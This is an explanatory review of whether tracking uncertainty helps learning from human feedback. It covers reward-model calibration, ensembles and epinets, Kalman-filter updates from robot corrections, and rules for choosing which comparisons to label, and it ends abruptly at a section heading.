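# Uncertainty in learning from human feedback: whether it speeds learning, and how well calibrated preference models are

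## What is learned from human feedback, and what it means to track uncertainty

Learning from human feedback is a way to train a machine when nobody can write down exactly what it should aim for. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that score highly under a rule supplied by a designer. That rule is easy to write for chess but much harder for summarising an article or carrying a cup of coffee across an office, and a careless rule lets the system score well in ways the designer never wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that has played a decisive part in training large language models. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, the system infers a scoring rule from their judgements, and it then trains to score well under that rule.

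The learned scoring rule is called a reward model or preference model. It gives a response or behaviour a single number, the reward, and the difference between two responses' rewards should predict which one people will prefer. The human judgements, or labels, are the expensive part. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons between summaries, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work.

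It matters how much a system learns from each label. Most reward models produce a single best estimate of what people want, without indicating how uncertain that estimate is. A system could also estimate its uncertainty, and several research groups have argued that this would let it learn from fewer labels. Whether it does is disputed, and the answer depends partly on whether the estimated uncertainty is higher where the reward model is wrong.

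### Comparisons and corrections

In a comparison, a person looks at two responses to the same request, or two clips of a robot moving, and picks the better one. People find this easier than giving scores, and Kaufmann and colleagues say comparisons are less biased and more consistent than absolute ratings. But each label carries little information. A choice between two long answers doesn't show which of their many differences decided it, so a reward model can easily learn to reward the wrong one.

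In a correction, the person changes what the system did. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying coffee for its user. The robot already avoids obstacles, but it has no information on whether the user minds coffee passing over a laptop or across a table. It proposes a path, and the user pushes the arm away from the laptop. The robot treats the corrected path as having a higher reward than its own, but not necessarily the highest possible. It then adjusts the weight its reward function gives each feature of a path, such as closeness to the laptop.

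The table is near the laptop, so the same push also moved the arm away from the table. A robot that keeps only a best guess of what the user wants will now avoid both, even though the user may have wanted the coffee to go over the table. The push was good evidence about the laptop but poor evidence about the table, and a best guess doesn't record that difference.

A correction can also be treated as a comparison in which the corrected behaviour is preferred to the original. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this idea to a 2020 proposal that its proposers did not test. Treating corrections this way lets the same mathematics cover both kinds of feedback.

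### From choices to a best guess

That mathematics is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns a difference in reward into a probability of being chosen:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two responses. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result because the formula uses only the difference. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The formula allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes, since even with a difference of 1, about 27% of choices go to the response with the lower reward.

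The rewards can't be observed, so they are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. If the reward difference were 0, the probability of that exact run of choices would be about 0.0010. With a difference of 0.85, the formula gives A a probability of 0.70 and the same run a probability of about 0.0022. No other difference makes the run more probable, so 0.85 is the point estimate.

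If seventy of a hundred raters choose A, the maximum likelihood estimate is again 0.85, although the evidence is far stronger. A difference of 0.85 makes the ten raters' choices only 2.3 times as likely as indifference would, but it makes the hundred raters' choices about 3,700 times as likely.

A reward model for text works on the same principle, but it computes rewards from the text with a neural network instead of keeping a separate number for each response. All responses share the network's millions or billions of parameters, so a label on one pair shifts the predictions for many others. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the log probability of each observed choice. For a single label, the push on the reward difference equals one minus the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, a rater who picks A produces a push of 0.27 toward A, and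 a rater who picks B produces a push of 0.73 toward B. Surprising labels therefore produce a larger push, but its size is the same whether the 0.73 rests on ten earlier labels or ten thousand.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that track their uncertainty, describes the standard approach as neglecting the uncertainty that comes from training on a finite dataset. Its alternative adds upper and lower bounds to each predicted reward.

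### Two reasons for a prediction of one half

Such bounds should reflect only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how often each label occurs and should shrink as labels come in. Predictions can also be unsure because of aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the judgements themselves. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew exactly how often each label occurs. Whether another label is worth buying therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

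Two reward models both give a probability of 0.5 that a rater will prefer the first of two answers. In the coin-toss model, raters choose between the answers as if by tossing a coin. In the consensus model, all raters agree on which answer is better, but each answer is equally likely to be the one they agree on. When two raters judge the pair, the models predict the following.

| | Both choose the first answer | They split | Both choose the second answer |
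|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Consensus model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Once one rater has chosen the first answer, the coin-toss model's probability that the next rater will choose it too is still 0.5 (0.25 divided by 0.5). The consensus model's probability rises from 0.5 to 1 (0.5 divided by 0.5), so one label has removed all of its uncertainty.

The two models differ in their joint predictions, which give probabilities for several labels together, but not in their marginal predictions, which cover one label at a time. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that people might call a rabbit or a duck. A companion paper, *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), uses two coins and adds a decision. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that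 always lands tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible over a long series should flip the unknown coin first, then keep it if it shows heads and switch to the fair coin if it shows tails. Marginal predictions give no reason to start with either coin, since each has a 0.5 probability of landing heads.

The loss from ignoring this can grow with the number of options. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a case with many fair coins and one unknown coin. A learner that uses only marginal predictions has to guess which coin to test, and its expected losses rise in proportion to the number of coins. Joint predictions over two flips are enough to identify the informative coin.

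*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that good performance in a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. The epistemic-network paper proves that nearly perfect joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions in every problem, but that in at least one problem a network with nearly perfect marginal predictions acts no better than at random. The second result shows only that such a problem exists, not how often choosing which comparisons to label is one.

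The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also less fixed than the example suggests. *JUCAL* points out that measuring further features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, their choices look random, but recording who made each choice makes much of that variation predictable. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on neural networks that represent epistemic uncertainty, cites recent work that questions whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large models. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty from a large reward model may well include some aleatoric uncertainty.

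### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same task and see where they disagree. Models with different parameters can fit a finite set of labels about equally well, and they may make different predictions on new cases. Gleave and Irving build such an ensemble by copying one pre-trained language model several times and giving each copy its own randomly initialized final layer. They train each copy on its own random half of the labels, counted double, and use the variance of the members' predicted probabilities to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If every member gives 0.5, the ensemble reproduces the coin-toss model. If half the members give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the probability that two raters both choose the first answer rises from 0.25 to 0.41 (the average of 0.81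 and 0.01), most of the way to its value under the consensus model. Ensembles take a lot of compute, however, and in practice they often have ten members or fewer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses less compute by having many small output heads share one language-model body.

An epistemic neural network takes the same idea further. It is a network with an extra input, the epistemic index z, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each value of z yields one complete and plausible reward function, and variation across values of z represents doubt that more data could remove. For two raters with choices y₁ and y₂, the joint prediction is

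P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of P(y₁ given z) × P(y₂ given z)

An ensemble is the special case in which z is the member's number. The epistemic-network paper also introduces the epinet, a small network attached to a large one. The epinet takes in the large network's internal features together with z and adds a correction to its output. Part of the epinet is a random function that never changes during training, so different values of z give different predictions from the start. During training, the rest of the epinet learns to cancel this disagreement where there are data, but elsewhere the disagreement tends to persist. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks.

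The fixed random part made a large difference in the *Neural Testbed* experiments, where Osband and colleagues compared methods on small artificial classification problems. They scored each method by how far its joint predictions of ten labels were from the truth, so lower scores are better. A single network scored 1.367, and a plain ensemble hardly improved on it at 1.356. An ensemble whose members each included a fixed random function scored 1.015. These were toy problems with two-dimensional inputs, but they show that training several networks does not by itself produce a useful measure of ignorance.

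### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. When a reward model compares two responses, its confidence is the probability it assigns to the response it scores higher, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

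The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

In this formula, n is the total number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of predictions in that bin that are correct, and confₘ is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin. Suppose a reward model predicts 100 human choices.

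| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.045, but this single figure doesn't show that the model is overconfident throughout, and most overconfident where its confidence is highest. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) extends the method to rankings of several responses by comparing the predicted probability of a ranking with how often it occurs, and applies the measure to reward models.

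A low ECE does not show that a reward model can tell easy comparisons from hard ones. A model that assigned a confidence of 0.66 to every comparison and was right 66% of the time would have an ECE of zero. ECE also measures only marginal predictions, so it cannot distinguish the coin-toss model from the consensus model. In *Neural Testbed*, for example, the single network had an ECE of 0.078 and the ensemble with fixed random functions had 0.085, so the ensemble was, if anything, slightly worse calibrated, even though its joint predictions were much better. For the same reason, *RewardUQ* calls for accuracy and calibration in the confidence bounds as well as in the preference probabilities.

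### Two claims, and two places to save labels

Some papers claim that a learner needs fewer labels if it tracks uncertainty explicitly, meaning that it keeps a representation of its epistemic uncertainty and updates it with each label. Losey and O'Malley report faster learning from corrections. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports large savings in labels for language models, and Asghari and colleagues later report a more than tenfold gain from a method with several new components. In both of these Google DeepMind studies, however, the raters were simulated and chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula itself. Gleave and Irving, who used human labels, found no saving from using an ensemble to choose the comparisons.

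The other claim is that preference models' estimated uncertainty is high on the comparisons they get wrong. When raters disagree, a model is wrong to the extent that its predicted probability differs from the actual share of raters who choose an option. If 70% of raters prefer A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has made no error when the next rater picks B. If estimated uncertainty does not track this difference, there is no reason to expect a system that uses it to choose questions to do better than one that chooses them at random.

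Uncertainty has other uses, such as making a robot cautious about the table once its user has stopped giving corrections, but those don't reduce the number of labels needed. Using uncertainty to set the size of each update can. After a correction, a system can make large changes to the weights it is unsure of and barely change the settled ones. Losey and O'Malley do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements.

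Choosing which comparisons to send to raters can also reduce the number of labels needed. Random selection ignores how informative each answer would be. Active selection tries to choose pairs like the one in the consensus model, where a single answer is enough to determine the preference, and to skip pairs where raters are equally likely to choose either option.

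## How uncertainty sets the size of each update when learning from corrections

A point estimate doesn't record how much evidence it is based on, so if a robot stores only a point estimate, its designer has to set the size of each update some other way.

### The preference perceptron

Losey and O'Malley took as their baseline the preference perceptron, a rule that Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced for learning from improved versions of a system's output. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as how much of the path runs over a laptop. Let w be the estimated weights, f the feature totals along the robot's path, and f′ the totals along the corrected path. After each correction the robot sets

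w ← w + α (f′ − f)

where α is a fixed learning rate. Suppose a push lowers the laptop feature from 0.6 to 0.2 and the table feature from 0.5 to 0.3. With α at 0.5, the laptop weight falls by 0.2 and the table weight by 0.1. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights and waits for the next correction.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applies this simple rule to robot arms and bounds its average regret, the reward lost by not following the best path. The bound assumes that each correction closes, on average, a fixed share of the gap between the robot's path and the best one, with an allowance for bad corrections. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same update as a form of gradient descent. Its worst-case bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of corrections,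 so four times as many corrections halve the bound on average regret. These results show that a robot that keeps only a best guess does learn, but how fast it learns is disputed.

In the original algorithm, the fixed rate α hardly matters, because the weights start at zero and the best path depends only on their proportions. Doubling α doubles every weight and leaves the path unchanged. The rate matters more in robot studies such as *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), where the weight on path length is fixed and α determines how quickly the weights on other features change relative to it.

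Losey and colleagues also derive the perceptron's weights as the most probable ones, given a bell-shaped prior with variance α and a simplified model of how people correct robots. In that model, each correction moves the peak of the probability curve but leaves its variance at α, so using the perceptron means assuming that corrections never reduce uncertainty about the weights.

### From a learning rate to a gain matrix

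Losey and O'Malley keep the feature difference f′ − f and replace α with a matrix K, the Kalman gain. They treat each correction as a noisy measurement of the user's true preference weights, which stay the same between corrections apart from a small random drift with covariance M. They assume that the user means to show the robot the best path under those weights, and that the corrected path's features differ from the intended ones by random errors with covariance N. This is a stronger assumption than the perceptron's, which is only that the corrected path is an improvement.

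The robot's own path is the best one under its current estimate, so f is also its prediction of what the user will show it. The difference f′ − f is then a prediction error, which the filter uses as follows.

1. Add the drift to the current covariance: S = P + M. The diagonal of P holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries record whether errors in two weights tend to go together.
2. Work out H, the change in the best path's features for a small change in each weight. If the laptop is far from the path, changing its weight alters nothing and the matching entry of H is zero.
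3. Compute the gain: K = S Hᵀ (H S Hᵀ + N)⁻¹.
4. Update the weights: w ← w + K (f′ − f).
5. Update the covariance: P ← (I − K H) S.

With a single weight and H equal to 1, the gain is S / (S + N), where S is the robot's uncertainty and N is the noise in the correction. The gain is close to 1 when S is much larger than N, and close to 0 when S is much smaller.

The laptop-and-table case shows what the matrix adds. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 1, the noise variance is 1 and there is no drift. The robot's path runs beside the laptop, so the laptop feature responds fully to its weight (an entry of 1 in H), but the table feature responds only weakly to its own (0.2).

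| | Laptop weight | Table weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the first push | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Variance after the first push | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Variance after ten such pushes | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Gain on the next correction, in a scene where both features respond fully | 0.08 | 0.42 |

After ten pushes, the robot's estimate of the laptop weight is largely settled, but most of its original uncertainty about the table weight remains. If the next correction changes both features equally, the filter moves the table weight five times as far as the laptop weight, while the perceptron moves both weights equally.

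The off-diagonal entries of H matter when the laptop and the table are so close together that avoiding one means avoiding the other. Suppose a change in either weight has the same effect on both features, so every entry of H is 1. One push then cuts the variance of the sum of the two weights from 2 to 0.4 but leaves the variance of their difference at 2. The robot has learned that the user wants it to avoid the laptop and table together, but not which of them matters to the user.

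Suppose the next scene contains only the laptop, and the user pushes harder than the robot predicted. The filter's gains are 0.375 for the laptop weight and −0.25 for the table weight. The filter lowers the laptop weight and raises the table weight, because the laptop now accounts for more of the earlier push. The perceptron does not update the table weight, because the table feature did not change.

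### When a schedule does the same job

An example with one weight shows that much of the filter's advantage over a fixed rate does not depend on covariance. The true weight is 1, the first guess is 0, and the prior variance, noise variance and H are all 1, with no drift. The table gives the expected estimate after each correction, with the mean squared error in brackets.

| Corrections | Kalman gain | Kalman filter | Fixed rate of 0.1 | Fixed rate of 0.5 |
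|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.10 (0.82) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 (0.33) | 0.19 (0.67) | 0.75 (0.38) |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 (0.25) | 0.27 (0.56) | 0.88 (0.34) |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.80 (0.20) | 0.34 (0.46) | 0.94 (0.34) |

The rate of 0.1 is slow. The rate of 0.5 reaches the true weight faster than the filter on average, but each correction still pulls the estimate halfway towards a noisy measurement, so the estimate's variance settles at one third while the filter's error keeps shrinking.

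Each fixed rate matches the Kalman gain at one level of uncertainty. A robot with a fixed rate of 0.5 treats every correction as if it were the first, because 0.5 is the Kalman gain when the variance is 1. After eight corrections, the variance falls to one ninth and the gain to 0.1, so a robot with a fixed rate of 0.1 treats its first correction as if eight had come before. Fixed rates do suit users who change their minds. If the true weight drifted with a variance of 0.5 between corrections, the Kalman gain would stay at 0.5.

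Without drift, the gains in the table are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A robot can get the same estimates as the filter just by counting corrections and setting its rate to 1/(t + 1) on correction number t. For other starting values the rate is 1/(t + N/P₀), where P₀ is the prior variance, so the designer only has to choose the constant N/P₀. The same schedule works for any number of features, as long as they start equally uncertain and each correction is equally informative about all of them.

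Explicit uncertainty tracking therefore matters for the size of updates when the evidence is uneven, as when users have corrected some features more than others or some corrections are noisier. Even then, a separate running total for each feature is enough if it is always clear which feature a correction concerns. The full covariance matrix is necessary only when a correction could concern more than one feature, as with the adjacent laptop and table. This matrix has four entries for two features and a million for a thousand, so it is impractical for a network with billions of parameters.

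### Adaptive learning rates as implicit uncertainty

The usual methods for training large networks give each parameter its own learning rate, which partly substitutes for setting update sizes by uncertainty. Adam, one of the most widely used, divides each parameter's average recent gradient (the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that parameter) by the root mean square of its past gradients.

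Bencomo, Snell and Griffiths (2023) show in *Implicit Maximum a Posteriori Filtering via Adaptive Optimization* that, for linear problems with Gaussian noise, some matrix of learning rates makes a fixed number of gradient steps give the same estimate as a Kalman filter. The reverse also holds, so choosing the learning rates implicitly chooses a prior covariance. In their experiments, filters built from optimisers such as Adam matched or beat classical filters on baseline tasks, and they suggest that tuning an optimiser is easier than specifying the filter correctly.

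*Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) derives Adam's learning rates by giving each parameter its own one-dimensional Kalman filter. The filter treats gradients as measurements and uses the variance of the parameter's estimate as the learning rate. Each parameter's best value shifts as the other parameters change, so the filter adds a fixed amount η² to the variance at each step. A gradient g reduces a variance of σ² by about σ⁴g². The increase and reduction balance when σ² equals η divided by the root mean square of g, which is Adam's rate. When the data carry little information about a parameter, the variance stays near its prior value, and the method behaves like gradient descent with a constant rate.

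Aitchison's filters leave out correlations between parameters, because a neural network has too many to track. This includes the correlation between the laptop and table weights when the two objects are adjacent. Adam can also go wrong in the easier case where the features are separate. Suppose ten pushes each lower the laptop feature by 1 and, as a side effect, the table feature by 0.2. Adam divides each average gradient by its typical size, which makes both equal to 1, so it moves the two weights equally far. A small but consistent side effect then counts as much as the change the user wanted. The perceptron would have moved the table weight only a fifth as far as the laptop weight.

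Per-parameter rates did not reliably improve learning in Aitchison's own tests either. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, a network misclassified 7.1% of test images when trained with Adam and 5.2% when trained with ordinary gradient descent. Those tests used a large labelled dataset, so they don't measure how many labels each method needs.

*Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026), a theoretical paper on adapting language models, describes gradient descent as a limiting case of Kalman filtering, one that discards epistemic uncertainty. This fits Bencomo and colleagues' result. A learning rate always implies some covariance, but in plain gradient descent the designer chooses that covariance and evidence doesn't change it.

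### What Losey and O'Malley's simulations compared

Losey and O'Malley tested their filter on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, with unknown weights for the laptop and the table. The 48 environments differed in starting position and in where the laptop and table were. One robot learned with the perceptron and another with the Kalman filter, both in randomly chosen environments. A third used the filter and also chose its environments. They ran the first two robots 100 times each, and the third once because its choices involved no randomness.

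The simulated user corrected only the point on each path that was furthest from its intended position, moving it closer to that position. Such corrections are biased, since their errors don't cancel out over time, and they break the filter's assumption of Gaussian noise. This makes the test harder than one where the user behaves exactly as the filter assumes.

At each step, Losey and O'Malley set the perceptron's learning rate to the average of the diagonal entries of the filter's gain across all the filter's runs. The perceptron therefore already had a schedule of roughly the right size, so the comparison shows what the filter adds beyond such a schedule.

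The true weights were +1 and −1. In one experiment, both estimates started at 0 with a variance of 1. In the other, the first estimate started at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, so the robot was rightly confident in it, and the second started at 0 with a variance of 1. If H and the noise variance were both 1, the filter's gains in the second experiment would start at about 0.01 and 0.5. A perceptron that used their average, 0.255, for both weights would move the first estimate about 26 times as far as the filter does and the second about half as far.

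In both experiments the filter had lower estimation error and lower regret than the perceptron, even though the corrections were biased. Losey and O'Malley show these results as learning curves and don't say how many corrections the filter saved. They also computed the regret of the perceptron and the plain filter from estimates averaged over the runs, which hides the scatter between runs. In the one-weight example, a fixed rate of 0.5 would look better than the Kalman filter on that measure, even though the fixed rate has a higher mean squared error from the second correction onwards.

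Besides its covariance, the filter had the advantage of a model, used through H, of how the features would respond in each environment, which the perceptron lacked. Losey and O'Malley did not test a point-estimate rule that used H, or one with a separate schedule for each weight. Their results are good evidence that a gain matrix works better than a single rate, but weaker evidence that a robot must store a covariance to get most of the benefit.

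Before each correction, the third robot picked the environment that would leave the smallest covariance, a form of optimal experimental design. It could do this in advance because the covariance update doesn't depend on what the user does. The best environments were those where a small change in the weights would alter the path's features a lot. In the one-weight example, doubling H lets one correction cut the variance from 1 to 0.2, which would otherwise take four corrections. Choosing a good environment can therefore save more corrections than choosing the right step size.

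The gap between the perceptron and the plain filter shows the effect of the update, and the gap between the two filter robots shows the effect of choosing environments. Losey and O'Malley found that choosing helped most when one weight was already well known and the other was not. However, the result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much it depends on the details of the simulation. No robot learned with the perceptron in the environments the filter would have chosen, so the simulation also doesn't show whether well-chosen environments make the gain matrix unnecessary.

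### Later studies of physical corrections

Losey and colleagues (2021) came closest to directly testing whether a robot needs more than a point estimate. They wanted robots to learn while the user was still pushing, and keeping a full probability distribution over the weights was too slow for that. They compared a point estimate with a full distribution in a small simulation with one unknown weight, where the distribution covered only two possible values, 0 and 1. They set the point estimate's learning rate so that both methods would agree after the first correction.

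When the simulated user behaved as the robot's model assumed, normalised regret was 0.55 with the full distribution and 0.62 with the point estimate. Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot that doesn't learn, but it is still an 11% reduction. The simulation had only one unknown weight, so it could not test the situation in which tracking uncertainty should help most, when there is more evidence about some features than others.

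They also tried to solve the laptop-and-table problem without tracking uncertainty about the weights. Their one-at-a-time rule updates only the feature that a correction changed most, on the assumption that the user meant to change one thing. They tested it with a simulated user who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull it towards their own body. On average, this user had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps when it used the ordinary perceptron rule and 3.56 when it used the one-at-a-time rule, about a third fewer. With a perfectly accurate user, the two rules performed identically. The one-at-a-time rule should do worse when a user really does want to change two things with one push, because it updates only one of them.

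In a user study with ten people and a real robot arm, Losey and colleagues found that people spent less effort and time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that did not. The learning robot kept only a point estimate, so the study does not show whether uncertainty would have helped it learn faster.

The size of the update can also depend on uncertainty about whether the robot's features explain the correction. A user may be pushing the arm because of something those features leave out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), compares the effort the user made with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Effort well above that minimum suggests that the user was trying to change something else. The robot then multiplies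 its learning rate by the estimated probability that its features explain the push.

In the filter's terms, this resembles raising the noise variance for a single correction. With a prior variance of 1, raising the noise variance from 1 to 9 lowers the gain from 0.5 to 0.1. But the robot still doesn't track a variance for each weight, and it judges each push separately. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier study of the same idea, found much less unintended learning from irrelevant corrections and no loss of performance with relevant ones. The method therefore helps the robot avoid learning the wrong things, but this result doesn't show that it needs fewer corrections to learn the right ones.

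Corrections can also depend on each other. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the robot learns from a connected series of pushes instead of treating each push separately. If a user pushes twice to fix one problem and a Kalman filter treats the pushes as independent measurements, its variance shrinks too quickly and it gives later corrections too little weight.

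### Recent work on corrections and edits

Some recent studies try to learn more from each correction while still keeping only a point estimate. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people. They turned each correction into comparisons between the corrected path and the robot's planned path, in one version matching the two at 30 points along the way. They also used the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in, assuming that the person saw it as getting worse. The comparisons from after the intervention were better for inferring the person's goal, and those from before it did well at predicting corrections. They judged their method on these two tasks, not on how many corrections it needed.

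Thirty comparisons from one correction also provide less information than thirty separate labels, because they all come from a single hand movement. A learner that tracked its uncertainty would have to account for this to avoid becoming overconfident.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses a different kind of correction. The robot repeats the same motion while the user rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Since only an object has moved, only that object can explain the edit. In one test, the robot needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. Corrections to the robot's path didn't teach any of the models that the laptop was the problem, but edits that moved the laptop away taught one of them something close to the truth.

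None of these models tracked its uncertainty, and Ngui and colleagues generated the demonstrations themselves. Their result still shows a limit on what any update rule can do. When every correction affects the cup and the laptop together, the variance of the difference between their weights does not shrink. A covariance matrix would record this remaining uncertainty, but the robot would need a different kind of evidence to reduce it.

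*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that lets annotators correct what a preference model learns from their choices. After an annotator chooses between two responses, the system displays statements of what the model would infer from the choice, and the annotator confirms or changes them. Training uses the answers as a Gaussian prior on the model's weights, centred on what the annotator stated. The prior influences how far later choices move each weight, as the prior variance does in a Kalman filter, but the final result is a point estimate.

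Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study users who edit a model's emails and summaries before using them. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate or as the preferred response in a comparison with the original. The amount of editing can also serve as a measure of cost, since a heavily edited response was probably a poor one. Their theory of learning from costs uses uncertainty directly, by planning for the worst case among all cost functions consistent with the data, but they call this impractical to compute in general and leave it out of their experiments.

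In the experiments, uncertainty affects only which trained model answers each request. Misra and colleagues trained one model to imitate the edits, one on comparisons and one on both together. Over 200 further requests, a selection rule picked the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − c × √(log t / n)

where t is the number of requests so far, n is how often that model has answered, and c sets how strongly the rule favours models it has rarely tried. Another language model played the user. The training edits came either from a thorough user, who fixed everything, or from a partial user, who fixed a few things at a time. The table gives the average edit cost, so lower is better.

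| | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection rule | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The selection rule was never the best option. Misra and colleagues favour it because its worst shortfall from the best method was smaller than any other option's, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for the model trained on both together. That difference is well within the variation between runs. They acknowledge that the rule is at a disadvantage when one model is always best, because it uses some requests to try the others. Their main experiments don't show whether allowing for uncertainty helped, because they include no greedy version that always uses the model with the lowest average cost so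 far.

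## Choosing what to ask while a language model is being trained

A language model can write a hundred responses to a prompt (the request it answers) in less time than a rater needs to read two. A training system can therefore generate many responses to each prompt and send raters only the pair expected to be most informative. The most striking claims that uncertainty speeds learning come from this setting. They depend on the rule for choosing the pair and on what else differed when researchers compared that rule with ordinary training.

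### Four rules for picking a pair

Suppose a language model has written responses A, B and C, and an ensemble of three reward models gives them these rewards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.00 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the rewards into a predicted probability for each pair. The last column shows how much the prediction varies across members.

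| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.005 |
| A preferred to C | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.109 |
| B preferred to C | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.169 |

Passive sampling uses neither table. It sends raters whichever two responses the language model produces, so if A, B and C are equally likely, each pair comes up a third of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe this as standard practice.

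Boltzmann selection needs only a point estimate of the rewards. It draws two different responses, each with a probability proportional to exp(reward / temperature), so a lower temperature favours high rewards more strongly. Using the averages as the point estimate, at a temperature of 1 it picks A and B 64% of the time, A and C 32%, and B and C 4%. At a temperature of 0.1 it picks A and B 99.9% of the time, and at a very high temperature it becomes passive sampling.

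Asking a rater to compare A and B is a poor use of a label, because all three members make similar predictions about that pair. If each member starts with a one-in-three chance of being right, member 3's chance rises only to 0.38 if the rater prefers A and falls to 0.18 if the rater prefers B. A label on B and C would move member 3's chance to either 0.03 or 0.85.

Infomax finds such pairs by computing every member's prediction for every pair and picking the pair whose predictions vary most between members, in this case B and C. The rule also separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The members' average probability that B wins is 0.63, which gives the label a total variance of 0.234. Disagreement between members accounts for 0.169 of that, and the remaining 0.065 is randomness the members predict in the raters' choices. For the pair in the coin-toss model, the disagreement would be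 zero, so infomax would not choose it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) already used this rule to choose clips of simulated robots and video games for labelling. It describes the rule as a crude approximation and reports that using it made learning worse in some tasks.

Double Thompson sampling draws one member at random and takes that member's highest-scoring response. It then keeps drawing members until one has a different top response. Members 1 and 2 both score A highest and member 3 scores C highest, so the pair is A and C. The rule never selects B, because no member gives it the highest reward.

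Infomax can waste labels on comparing two responses that are clearly not the best, which double Thompson sampling avoids. If every reward for B and C were 10 points lower, all three members would put A far ahead, but the difference between B and C would be unchanged, so infomax would still choose that pair. The label could no longer affect which response is best for this prompt, though it might help with other prompts because they share the same parameters. Double Thompson sampling wouldn't do well on this prompt either. Every draw would favour A, so after a set number of draws (30 in Dwaracherla and colleagues' version) it would pair A with a response picked at random, and every member would already predict the result with over 99.9% confidence.

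### A fixed language model and a growing reward model

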